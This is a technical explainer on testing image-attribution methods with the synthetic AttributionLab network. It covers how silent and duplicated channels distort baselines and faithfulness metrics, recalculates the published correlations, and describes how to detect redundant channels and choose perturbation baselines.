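The main AttributionLab task is to label an image with the colour that has the most pixels. Each image has a dark grey background (20, 20, 20) and four patches that don't overlap, each a triangle, square or circle of random size. Every patch has its own colour, but each pixel in it takes that colour with probability one half and otherwise keeps the background value.

The network begins by recognising individual brightness values. For a whole number $x$, the function

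$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two of these functions gives a detector for a single number $N$:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

With $N = 5$, an input of 5 is greater than 4 but not greater than 5, so the detector outputs 1. An input of 6 is greater than both, so the two terms cancel.

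A colour detector combines three number detectors, one each for the red, green and blue values it is looking for:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

The result is 1 only if all three values match. The network has one such detector for each target colour and one for the background, and each silent channel computes

$$R = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_i C_i\Big)$$

If any detector recognises the pixel, the sum is 1 and $R$ is 0. If none does, $R$ is 1. In a network where orange is a target colour, the detectors respond to four example pixels as follows.

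| Pixel | Orange detector | Background detector | Silent channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (255, 127, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Background (20, 20, 20) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Almost background (19, 20, 20) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The silent channels respond fully to black, and just as strongly to a grey that differs from the background by one brightness level in one colour. A trained network would probably react less strongly to such a small difference, since trained channels usually respond more gradually as their input moves away from familiar values.

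After the colour detectors comes an accumulator, a stack of convolutional layers that counts the pixels of each colour. The simplest accumulator gives every pixel a weight of 1. For a 6×6 image, a 3×3 filter that moves three pixels at a time produces four partial counts, and a 2×2 filter adds them up. Trained networks don't have such tidy weights, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version with irregular ones. In that version, several filters count the same pixels with different weights and the next layer combines the results. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight of filter $i$ at position $j$, and $m_i$ is the weight that the next layer gives to filter $i$, the count is correct whenever

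$$\sum_i w_{ij}\,m_i = 1 \quad \text{for every position } j.$$

For example, two filters could give weights of 0.3 and 0.7 to one pixel and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to its neighbour. The builder can choose some weights at random and solve for the rest.

The silent channels feed into the accumulator through random weights, so a black pixel shifts the colour counts unpredictably. These connections have no effect on the designed images, where the network is 100% accurate.

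The network only counts colours, so the correct attribution follows from its design. Each pixel of the winning colour gets +1 because it adds to that colour's lead. Each pixel of a rival colour gets −1, and background pixels get 0.

Zhang and colleagues score maps against this answer with precision and recall. Precision is the share of a map's attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the amount of attribution that the relevant pixels receive, compared with the amount they should receive. With $a_j$ for the attribution of pixel $j$ and $G$ for the set of relevant pixels,

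$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{j \in G}|a_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{j \in G}|a_j|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

These soft versions of the usual measures count each pixel in proportion to its attribution, rather than as in or out. The scores are computed three times: for positive attributions against the winning colour, for negative attributions against the rival colours, and for all attributions with the signs ignored. The pass mark of 0.5 is lenient, since a map with a precision of 0.5 puts half of its attribution on pixels that don't matter.

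Recall also depends on how the maps are rescaled. The rescaling divides positive attributions by the largest one and does the same for negative ones. If one relevant pixel has an attribution of 10 and the other relevant pixels have 1, the others shrink to 0.1 and recall falls to about 0.1, even though the map highlights exactly the right pixels.

### Which attribution methods passed

Integrated Gradients and occlusion failed with the usual black baseline but passed when Zhang and colleagues changed the baseline to the true background color, (20, 20, 20). Setting a background pixel to black activates the silent channels, which are inactive at the true color. With the black baseline, both methods therefore attribute the silent channels' effect to the pixel, as in the four-pixel example, when the pixel's attribution should be 0. That effect has a random sign, and Integrated Gradients did scatter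 positive and negative attributions over the background. These errors reduce precision a lot because at least half of a typical image is background.

This is the cleanest result in the study because only the baseline changed, while the network and the images stayed the same. The silent channels must have caused the failure with the black baseline. Without them, black would also have given the right answer, since neither black nor the background adds to any colour count. The true baseline does guarantee the right answer for the background, because Integrated Gradients always gives zero to a pixel that equals the baseline, but this doesn't explain why black failed. In a trained network, the evaluator isn't given the true baseline, and choosing one is a separate problem.

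Occlusion remained imperfect even with the right baseline. It covered windows of 5×5 pixels, and inside a patch about half of those pixels are background, so background and coloured pixels shared the attribution. Zhang and colleagues also measured occlusion's effect before the softmax, where the winning colour's score is just its own count. Covering a rival colour with the true background can't change that score, so occlusion can't detect the negative evidence.

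DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels well when the scoring ignored the signs of their attributions. With signs included, its precision and recall were low, because it often marked pixels of the winning colour as evidence against that colour and pixels of a rival colour as evidence for it. Its maps of ImageNet photographs looked similar, with positive and negative attributions on neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour. The correct attributions for those photographs are unknown, so the resemblance is only suggestive. DeepSHAP also used a black baseline, and the silent channels may have caused some of its sign errors.

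LIME's scores depended on how the image was first divided into segments. LIME gives all the pixels in a segment the same attribution, so a segment that mixes relevant and irrelevant pixels always produces errors. Two standard segmentation algorithms, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb, gave noticeably different scores. A longer version of the paper adds the Segment Anything Model, a large neural network trained to outline objects, which raised LIME's scores substantially. It also made LIME's maps for two ImageNet classifiers look tidier and closer to what a person would expect, but this does not measure their faithfulness.

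The remaining methods could find only positive evidence:

- Grad-CAM had high recall for the winning colour. Stretching its coarse map to full size blurred it, however, and among the eight methods ranked on the colour task it had the lowest F1 for positive evidence.
- Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that passes back only positive values, also had high recall.
- Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) adds noise to a hidden layer to find out which parts the prediction can do without. It came second on positive evidence, although its maps were blurred as well.
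- Extremal perturbation searches for a region of fixed size that preserves the output. Its recall was higher than its precision because the chosen size, 10% of the image, didn't suit the patches.

These methods pass for positive evidence, but they would miss all the evidence against a prediction, so passing is less useful to a user who wants that evidence.

### How the metrics compared with the known answer

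Zhang and colleagues then tested the faithfulness metrics. They ranked the attribution methods by F1 and by each metric, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the metric puts the methods in the correct order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. To compute the metrics, they replaced removed pixels with black, as is standard.

They report results for the colour task with and without the Unseen Data Effect, the network's reaction to unfamiliar values. They also report results for a second task, in which the network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30.

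| Task | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, with Unseen Data Effect | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Colour, without Unseen Data Effect | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Remainder | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Taken at face value, the figures count against Insertion, whose ranking of the methods was unrelated to the correct one. Insertion would be expected to be affected most because it started from an all-black canvas, on which all 50,176 pixels activate the silent channels, while Deletion started from the intact image.

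The near-perfect figures for the remainder task are an imperfect control because the metrics were different too. Black is the real background in that task, so blacking out a pixel creates nothing unfamiliar. But removing 30 white pixels at once leaves the remainder unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues removed pixels one at a time and counted the steps at which the output changed. They note that this count equals the number of white pixels removed so far. Since white pixels are also the correct answer, the adapted metrics compare a map with the ground truth almost directly, and agreement between the two was nearly guaranteed.

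The exact values on this task mean little as well. Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and LRP tied for the best possible Insertion area, 0.9754, so their order is arbitrary. Integrated Gradients also appears twice among the eleven methods, once with the usual baseline and once with the true one, although both baselines are black in this task.

### Problems with the comparison

The case that unfamiliar pixels damage the metrics rests on the two rows for the colour task, and these rows don't support it.

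With only eight methods ranked, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one of the six colour correlations, 0.81, does. The three differences between the rows are even less certain, since each is smaller than one standard error by the usual approximation.

It is also doubtful that the "without" network lacks the Unseen Data Effect. The appendix describing it says that its accumulator has uniform weights, unlike the original network's, but that its colour detector keeps the redundant channels and remains susceptible to the effect. The appendix concludes that the correlations do not improve significantly, while the main text says, from the same figures, that the metrics agree substantially less with the ground truth when the effect is present. The two accounts might be consistent if the silent channels in the uniform-weight network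 still activate but no longer feed into the accumulator, since the appendix also mentions a different number of redundant channels there. That reading still conflicts with the statement that the network remains susceptible.

The two rows also use different correct answers. The F1 ranking uses only positive evidence for the original network, but both positive and negative evidence for the uniform-weight network. This difference strongly affects methods that can't produce negative attributions, and IBA drops from second place to last. The printed ranks are below, with the original network first in each pair.

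| Method | F1 | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3 / 6 | 5 / 6 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 |
| LIME | 1 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Extremal perturbation | 4 / 7 | 6 / 8 | 7 / 7 | 8 / 8 |
| Occlusion | 6 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 / 3 | 8 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 3 |
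| IBA | 2 / 8 | 7 / 7 | 8 / 8 | 7 / 7 |

Deletion ranks the eight methods identically in both networks, so its reported rise from 0.47 to 0.61 can only come from the change in the F1 ranking.

The published correlations don't follow from these ranks either. For $n$ methods without ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. For Insertion on the original network, the squared differences add up to 114, so the correlation is $1 - 684/504 = -0.36$, not 0.02. The same formula applied to the printed ranks for the remainder task gives 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00, exactly as published.

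No other ordering of eight methods would give correlations of 0.42, 0.47, 0.61 or 0.65, because with eight untied ranks the correlation always equals 1 minus a multiple of 1/42. These values may come from a longer list of methods or from averaging over images, but the paper describes neither for this task.

The next table gives the correlations recalculated from the printed ranks, again with the original network first. The last two columns use the same F1 ranking for both networks.

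| Metric | Published | Recalculated | Positive evidence for both | All evidence for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 / 0.42 | −0.36 / 0.76 | −0.36 / −0.40 | 0.50 / 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 / 0.61 | −0.19 / 0.67 | −0.19 / −0.19 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.02 / 0.43 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.40 / 0.43 |

The recalculated differences between the networks are larger than the published ones, but most of the improvement disappears when both networks use the same F1 ranking. The last two columns are a rough check, because each F1 ranking was published for one network and may not hold for the other. Still, the choice between positive evidence and all evidence appears to matter more than the choice of network. Co-lead author Li lists the study as a 2023 workshop paper. The longer version has the same ranks for the uniform-weight network and the same remark that the correlations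 don't improve significantly.

From the original network to the uniform-weight one, DeepSHAP rises from last to first on Insertion and from sixth to second on Sensitivity-N, while the other seven methods keep almost the same order on Insertion. DeepSHAP's Sensitivity-N correlation was negative on the original network, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its sign errors, so it may make fewer of those errors on the uniform-weight network. Silent channels could explain the change. But DeepSHAP can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, so replacing irregular weights with uniform ones could have changed its maps even if unfamiliar pixels had no effect.

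The metrics may also disagree with the ground truth for a reason unrelated to silent channels. The ground truth gives every pixel of the winning colour the same value, whereas Insertion and Deletion measure probabilities. If the colour counts go straight into the softmax, a lead of ten pixels over each of three other colours gives a probability above 0.999. Deleting relevant pixels would then not visibly change the probability until the lead was almost gone.

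AttributionLab reliably shows that a black baseline spoils Integrated Gradients and occlusion when silent channels respond to black. It is unknown how badly the silent channels damage the metrics' rankings, and the published correlations are not a reliable measure of that damage.

A better experiment would need only the original network. An evaluator would keep the attribution maps and F1 ranking fixed and run each metric twice, filling removed pixels first with black and then with (20, 20, 20). Both fills remove the same colour counts, but only black activates the silent channels, so any difference between the two runs would be due to those channels.

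## How to find duplicated and unused channels in a trained network

Zhang and colleagues knew where AttributionLab's silent channels were because they had built them in. In a trained network, an evaluator has to find redundant channels by measurement:

1. Run ordinary images through the network, record every channel's activations, and list the channels that never or rarely fire.
2. Search the remaining channels for copies, first by correlating them in pairs and then by predicting each channel from all the others in its layer.
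3. Remove the suspected channels, singly and in groups, and measure how much the output changes.
4. Record the activations again on the masked images that the faithfulness test will use, and compare the two recordings.

Researchers have published and tested versions of steps 1 to 3, mainly to shrink networks or to explain why wide ones work well. Step 4 follows from the definition of a silent channel. The published evidence for it is indirect and comes mostly from studies of how networks respond to unfamiliar photographs.

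### Record which channels fire on ordinary images

The images for step 1, called the calibration set, should come from the training data and go through the same random alterations as in training. For example, many training procedures pad small images with a black border and then crop them at random. Some training inputs then have black strips along their edges, so a channel that responds to these strips isn't silent.

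The recording should use each channel's values after the ReLU, because the next layer receives those. It should keep the maximum of each feature map as well as the average. A black patch might activate a single position in a 7×7 map, and averaging would shrink that response to 1/49 of its size. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) found in *DAVIS* that the maximum and the variance within a feature map, which averaging discards, help separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

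In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) count a channel as inactive if its largest absolute activation, over all positions and all training images, is no more than $10^{-12}$. Setting these channels to zero left the test error unchanged, and a threshold of $10^{-4}$ gave similar counts. To find channels that fire rarely, they compute the share of training images on which a channel exceeds one thousandth of its highest value.

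A small calibration set can't establish that a channel is silent. If a channel fires on none of 5,000 random images, its true firing rate could still be as high as about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, at 95% confidence. That would be about 770 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Running the trained network once on the full training set shows whether the channel fires on any of those images.

The number of inactive channels depends heavily on how the developer trained the network. Mehta and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on small photographs with four optimizers, including stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They also varied the L2 penalty and weight decay, which both pull weights towards zero.

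| Training | Inactive channels, CIFAR-10 | Inactive channels, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, L2 penalty of 0.0001 | 0% | 0% |
| Adam, no penalty | 3% | 0% |
| Adam, weight decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 3% |
| Adam, L2 penalty of 0.0001 | 71% | 47% |

They argue that a channel that fires on few images gets few corrections from the training error, while the penalty keeps shrinking it. On ImageNet, a harder task, the inactive channels disappeared. *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?* (2020) also links inactive channels to weight decay and large learning rates in networks that combine ReLU with batch normalization.

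Batch normalization parameters help distinguish a dead channel from one that is only silent on ordinary images. Batch normalization rescales a channel to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training data, giving $\hat{x}$, then computes $\gamma\hat{x} + \beta$ with a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. If $\gamma$ is positive, the channel passes the ReLU only when $\hat{x}$ exceeds $-\beta/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = -6$, the input must be more than six standard deviations above its mean. Ordinary images may never reach this threshold, but a masked image that reaches eight standard deviations produces an activation of 2. With $\gamma = 0.0001$ and $\beta = -0.0006$, the threshold is the same, but the same image produces an activation of only 0.0002, so the channel is dead for practical purposes.

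Mehta and colleagues separately counted the channels with a scale below 0.001. In the Adam networks with an L2 penalty of 0.0001, these made up 70% of channels on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the shares of inactive channels. This suggests that most of the inactive channels in those networks were effectively dead. In the Adam network without a penalty, 3% of channels never fired on CIFAR-10, but none had a scale below 0.001, so those inactive channels could be silent. An evaluator should therefore be more suspicious of inactive channels in a network trained without a weight penalty.

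### Search for copies and mixtures

The simplest search computes the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between every two channels in a layer, with each position in each image as one observation. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, turn each correlation into an amount of shared information and average it over the other $N-1$ channels in the layer:

$$\bar{R}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(1-\rho_{ij}^2\big)$$

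The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Strong correlations contribute far more than moderate ones: a correlation of 0.99 gives $-\tfrac12\ln(0.0199) = 1.96$ nats, while a correlation of 0.5 gives only 0.14.

In a wide layer, a channel's average overlap can still be low even if the channel has a copy. Suppose one channel in a 512-channel layer has a correlation of 0.99 with one other channel and is uncorrelated with the rest. Its average overlap is 1.96/511, or about 0.004 nats. A channel that has a correlation of just 0.1 with every other channel scores higher, at 0.005. An evaluator looking for copies should check each channel's largest overlap as well as its average.

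Pairwise correlation also misses mixtures. If a channel is the sum of ten independent channels of equal variance, its correlation with each is only 0.32 and its overlap with each is only 0.05 nats, yet the ten together reproduce it exactly. To find mixtures, the evaluator uses linear regression to predict each channel from all the others and records $R^2$, the share of the channel's variance that the prediction explains. With hundreds of predictors in a wide layer, the regression can fit noise, so the evaluator should fit it on some images and compute $R^2$ on others.

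Safaai and colleagues found that the two kinds of search suit different depths. For each channel, they looked for the smallest group of up to ten other channels in its layer that explained it almost as well as all the peers they considered. In the early layers, one peer was enough for 28% to 48% of the channels. In the deepest layers, 67% to 78% of the channels reached the limit of ten. The measure is relative, so one peer can count as enough even when all the peers together explain little.

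Principal component analysis (PCA) estimates how many channels a layer could do without. It finds the uncorrelated directions along which the activations vary most. Casper and colleagues count how many of these directions it takes to explain 95% of the variance. If a layer of 256 channels needs 100 directions, they count 156 channels as redundant. PCA doesn't identify which channels are copies, and it counts inactive channels as redundant too, because a channel that is always zero adds no variance. PCA therefore works best after step 1 has removed the inactive channels.

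Measured redundancy also depends on where the evaluator records the activations. Safaai and colleagues recorded them before BatchNorm and the ReLU. Suppose one channel detects edges that go from dark to light and another detects the opposite, so their values before the ReLU are $z$ and $-z$. Their correlation is −1, and the formula treats them as perfect copies. After the ReLU, each responds only to its own kind of edge. If $z$ is normally distributed around zero, their correlation is −0.47 and their overlap is 0.12 nats, and a linear formula can't recover either one from the other.

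### Remove channels and measure the output

Steps 1 and 2 identify channels that may be duplicated or unused, and removing them tests whether the network needs them on ordinary images. The evaluator can set an inactive channel to zero, but should replace a suspected copy with the value that the regression predicts from the other channels. Setting a copy to zero can change the output even when the network could do without it.

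Groups need separate tests. If three channels are identical, the other two can stand in for any one of them, but nothing is left to stand in for all three. The evaluator therefore has to decide first which channels to keep. Casper and colleagues describe how to adjust the outgoing weights afterwards. Let $A$ be a table of activations with one row per observation and one column per channel, $A'$ the same table with only the kept channels, and $W$ the original weights into the next layer. The new weights are

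$$W' = A'^{+}A\,W$$

where $A'^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A'$. This is the least-squares solution that brings the next layer's inputs as close as possible to their original values.

Accuracy is too coarse to measure the effect of removing channels. Removal can lower the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the predicted label, and the Deletion test measures that probability. The evaluator should record the change in the probability or score that the attribution map explains, including the largest change on any image.

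Casper and colleagues were early to distinguish the two properties that steps 2 and 3 measure. They call a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the output, and redundant if its activations are a linear combination of those of other units. A unit can have one property without the other. If an active channel is uncorrelated with the rest but its outgoing weights are zero, removing it doesn't change the output, even though no other channel could reproduce it. The weight-balanced copies described earlier are redundant, but setting one to zero changes the output greatly.

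They then measured how the numbers of both kinds grow as networks get wider, from a quarter of the normal width to four times it. They report the gain, the factor by which the number of such units grows when the width doubles. They expect a gain of 2 for untrained networks, which means that redundant units keep the same share of the network. If 40 of 100 units are redundant, a gain of 2.2 means that 88 of 200 are redundant after the width doubles.

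- In ResNet18, trained on ImageNet, prunable units multiplied much faster than the network grew, while redundant units only slightly outpaced it.
- In Inception-v3, also trained on ImageNet, prunable units again outpaced the network, but redundant units did not do so consistently. Hardware limits meant that only one layer could go beyond the normal width.
- In AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10, both kinds more than doubled. Changing the variance of the starting weights traded one kind for the other.

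Redundant units also more than doubled in networks trained on random labels, so their growth isn't a sign that a network has learned anything general.

These results suggest that a wide network has a larger share of suspect channels than a narrow one. They don't show how many channels can be removed, because the prunability test set random individual positions in the feature maps to zero, rather than whole channels. The test also checked only whether labels changed, and allowed changes on up to 20% of the images.

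### How well overlap predicts the effect of a removal

Removing every channel in turn is slow, so it would help if step 2 could predict the results of step 3. Safaai and colleagues tested this on three networks trained on CIFAR-100: ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2. Besides peer overlap, they computed a measure of input capture:

$$C_i = \tfrac12\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{v_i}{m}\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance of the channel's signal before BatchNorm, and $m$ is the median of these variances in the layer. The variance equals $w^\top \Sigma\, w$, where $w$ holds the channel's incoming weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the layer's inputs. A channel with the median variance scores $\tfrac12\ln 2 = 0.35$, and one with 15 times the median variance scores 1.39.

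They also measured each channel's task information by applying the overlap formula to the correlation between the channel's average activation and the margin by which the correct class beats its closest rival. Within a layer, the rank correlation between input capture and task information averaged 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.08. In untrained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks it was about 0.7, so the two measures become less correlated during training. In a set of ResNet-18 training runs tracked from start to finish, the correlation ended higher, at 0.22, but even then high input capture is little evidence that a channel matters for the task.

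Another drawback of input capture for an evaluator is that it can change when the network's function doesn't. Doubling a channel's incoming weights quadruples $v_i$, but BatchNorm can cancel the rescaling. Peer overlap doesn't have this problem, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

In the most direct test, Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without further training, and measured the damage as the rise in the network's error (its loss). Low input capture predicted low damage only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.125. Adding a measure of how well a few peer channels could reproduce the removed one raised the correlation to 0.171. In a larger analysis, input capture and overlap together explained 3.8% of the variation in damage.

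They then replaced each removed channel with a prediction from its eight best peers. Where removing the channel had raised the loss by more than 0.001, the replacement reduced the loss in 84.3% of cases and recovered a median of 68.7% of the damage. The regression's $R^2$ had a correlation of 0.42 with how much the replacement recovered, compared with 0.22 for task information. Among channels with similar task information, the correlation for $R^2$ fell to 0.22, and input capture and task information barely predicted recovery.

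This supports using regression to find copies, but the effects are too weak for it to replace removal. An $R^2$ of 0.9 still leaves a tenth of the channel's variance unexplained, and a later layer may depend on that tenth.

The last test removed many channels at once, at ten levels from 10% to 95%, with brief retraining after each removal. Each score below is the area under the curve of accuracy against computation saved, so higher is better.

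| Channels removed according to | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score based on input capture and overlap | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Best score based on task information | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Size of the weights | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Random choice | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |

Scores based on capture and overlap beat those based on task information in all three networks, by 8.0, 6.6 and 10.1 percentage points in the main comparison, which covers fewer methods. In VGG-16, however, they did worse than removing the channels with the smallest weights, and even the best of them did worse than removing channels at random. Their large lead over weight size in ResNet-18 mostly reflects how badly weight size did there, since random choice also beat it by a wide margin.

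Safaai and colleagues suggest that weight size works in VGG-16 because signal power per unit of weight varies less between its channels than in MobileNetV2, which makes weight size a good stand-in for input capture. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well, because the variation is 0.40 in VGG-16 and 0.69 in MobileNetV2 but only 0.33 in ResNet-18, where weight size did worse than chance. Weight size also beat the scores built on input capture itself, which a mere stand-in shouldn't do.

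### When other channels compensate

A removal can leave the output unchanged even though the network was using the channel. Suppose the output is

$$A + \mathrm{ReLU}(B - A)$$

and that channels A and B both equal 1 on ordinary images. The second term is then zero, and A supplies the whole output. If an evaluator sets A to zero, the second term rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. Only removing A and B together reveals that the network needs at least one of them.

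When researchers switch off one layer of a language model, later layers can change their output and partly compensate, which is called the Hydra effect. Safaai and colleagues measured support mainly from channels in the same layer, and they list compensation by later layers as a limitation of their study.

The evaluator can detect compensation by removing A while holding later channels at their original values. In the example, the second term stays at 0 and the output falls to 0, which shows A's direct contribution. If the output drops a lot in this test but doesn't change in an ordinary removal, something later has compensated.

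The compensating term in this example is a silent channel because it is zero whenever A equals B. Removing A activates it, and so does any masked image that lowers A more than B. Removing a channel can therefore put the network in the same kind of unfamiliar internal state as masking an image.

### Repeat the recording on masked images

Steps 1 to 3 describe the network only on ordinary images. Channels that match on those images may still respond differently on masked ones, and no amount of calibration data can rule this out. Step 4 therefore repeats the recording on the exact images that the test will use, with the same fill and the same range of masked fractions. A channel that was inactive in step 1 but becomes active in step 4 may affect the test result.

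For suspected copies, the evaluator applies the regression from step 2 to the masked images without refitting it. If the prediction error rises sharply, the channels no longer duplicate each other on those images. Some OOD detectors rely on the same principle. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) describes a family of methods that run PCA on the training activations and flag an input if the main directions reconstruct its activations poorly.

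Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a realistic network can contain silent channels that ordinary images don't reveal. They added channels to a ResNet-50 layer with offsets so negative that natural images never activated them, and accuracy on ImageNet didn't change. Synthetic images optimized to excite particular channels did activate them. On other OOD inputs, the altered networks behaved like the originals. A channel can therefore stay silent on one kind of unfamiliar image and fire on another, so a search for unused channels has to record activations on images masked the same way as in the faithfulness test.

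*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), a paper on OOD detection, recorded activations in the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average activation was nearly the same for every channel on familiar photographs, but it varied widely between channels on photographs of unfamiliar categories, with a few channels reaching very high values. Images of random noise produced a similar pattern, which is relevant to tests that fill removed pixels with noise.

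Sun and colleagues then capped all activations in that layer at the 90th percentile of their values on familiar images. With the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted fell from 58% to 31%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.1% to 73.8%. The high activations therefore affected the output but contributed little to accuracy on familiar images.

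BatchNorm appears to be part of the reason activations look abnormal on unfamiliar images, because it rescales those images with averages from the training data. Recomputing the averages on the unfamiliar images made the activations look normal again. An evaluator should therefore keep the network in evaluation mode, which uses the stored averages, because training mode would hide the effect. Networks with other kinds of normalization showed similar patterns, so BatchNorm can't be the only cause.

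The channels in this study were active on ordinary images too, so step 4 should also flag channels whose activations go far beyond their usual range. *TSRE* (2025), a successor to *ReAct*, uses each channel's mean and standard deviation to set a range for that channel and corrects values outside it.

*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) measured each channel's contribution to a class score as its activation times its weight, then ranked the channels by their average contribution on familiar images. Many channels contributed erratically on unfamiliar images, and dropping the lowest-ranked weights made those images easier to detect. On ImageNet, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar fell from 58% to 35%.

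The noise seems to come from channels that count against the class, not from unused ones. The ranking runs from negative to positive, so the channels that count against the class rank lowest. Sun and Li report that these were the erratic ones, while channels in the middle of the ranking contributed little on both familiar and unfamiliar images. In this layer, at least, most channels that were unimportant on ordinary images stayed unimportant on unfamiliar ones.

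Channels can also react strongly without affecting the output. ResNet-50 computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 channels, so the activations can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. Zöngür and colleagues found that activations along directions with little or no effect on the output separate very unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than the raw activations do. Finding many channels that react strongly therefore doesn't show that a faithfulness test is unreliable.

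The evaluator should rank suspected channels by their effect on the output for masked images. One way is to cap every channel at the highest value it reached on the calibration set and run the masked images again. The cap leaves the output on every calibration image unchanged and holds silent channels at zero, so any change on a masked image must come from activations above the calibration range. This check follows from reasoning and adapts the method in *ReAct*. It misses duplicated channels that start to differ while both stay within their calibration ranges. The regression error remains the better guide for those.

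## Choosing baselines and perturbations for a faithfulness test

Recording activations on masked images shows which redundant channels each edit disturbs, so an evaluator can compare edits before choosing one. Some methods keep the network fixed and try to make the edited images resemble its training data, while others train the network on edited images so that such images are no longer out-of-distribution.

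Training changes the network, so the test no longer measures the network that produced the attribution map, and previously silent channels may now contribute to its output. A realistic replacement leaves the network unchanged, but it adds the errors of whatever generated it and may restore the evidence the test was meant to remove.

### Fixed colours, blur and noise

A fixed fill needs the least computation, with one run of the network per edited image. It tests how the output would change if the removed pixels had that value. Silent channels stay silent only if the value is ordinary at that place in the image. AttributionLab has one correct fill, its dark grey background, but a photograph usually has none. Blur avoids odd colours, but the network may still recognise the blurred content. Independent noise is the riskiest fill for duplicated channels.

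Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, checked the standard metrics with two maps that contain no information about the network, one made of random numbers and one produced by an edge detector. Among 16 maps, the random one should rank last and the edge detector second to last. The table shows how often that happened in 15 combinations of dataset and network.

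| Metric | Edge detector second to last | Random map last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion with black | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Insertion on black | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Insertion on a blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

On average, the random map scored better than Grad-CAM on Deletion (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better). This is probably because a random map scatters black pixels over the whole image and breaks up every texture, while Grad-CAM removes one compact region. Silent channels may also contribute, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. The result still supports using a blurred starting image rather than a black one, and including maps that ought to fail in every evaluation.

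Adding noise to tabular data can also produce impossible records. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added Gaussian noise to five numerical features of US census records. About 72.9% of the resulting records were impossible, for example with a negative capital gain. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%. Most people have no capital gains or losses, so symmetric noise makes each of the two values negative about half the time, and at least one of them negative about 75% of the time. Matching the averages and correlations of the data is therefore not enough, and the evaluator should check the replacement values themselves. Drawing replacement records from similar real people avoids impossible values.

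### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, proposed a test called ROAD, for Remove and Debias. It estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings:

1. Remove a chosen share of the pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest.
2. Set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. Some neighbours are missing too, so solve for all the missing pixels together.
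3. Add a little noise, which makes the filled pixels harder to recognise.
4. Run the original network on the result and measure its accuracy. Lower is better.

In a single row of pixels with values 100, missing, missing, 160, interpolation fills the gaps with 120 and 140. This fill has no hard edges and takes little more compute than filling the missing pixels with black.

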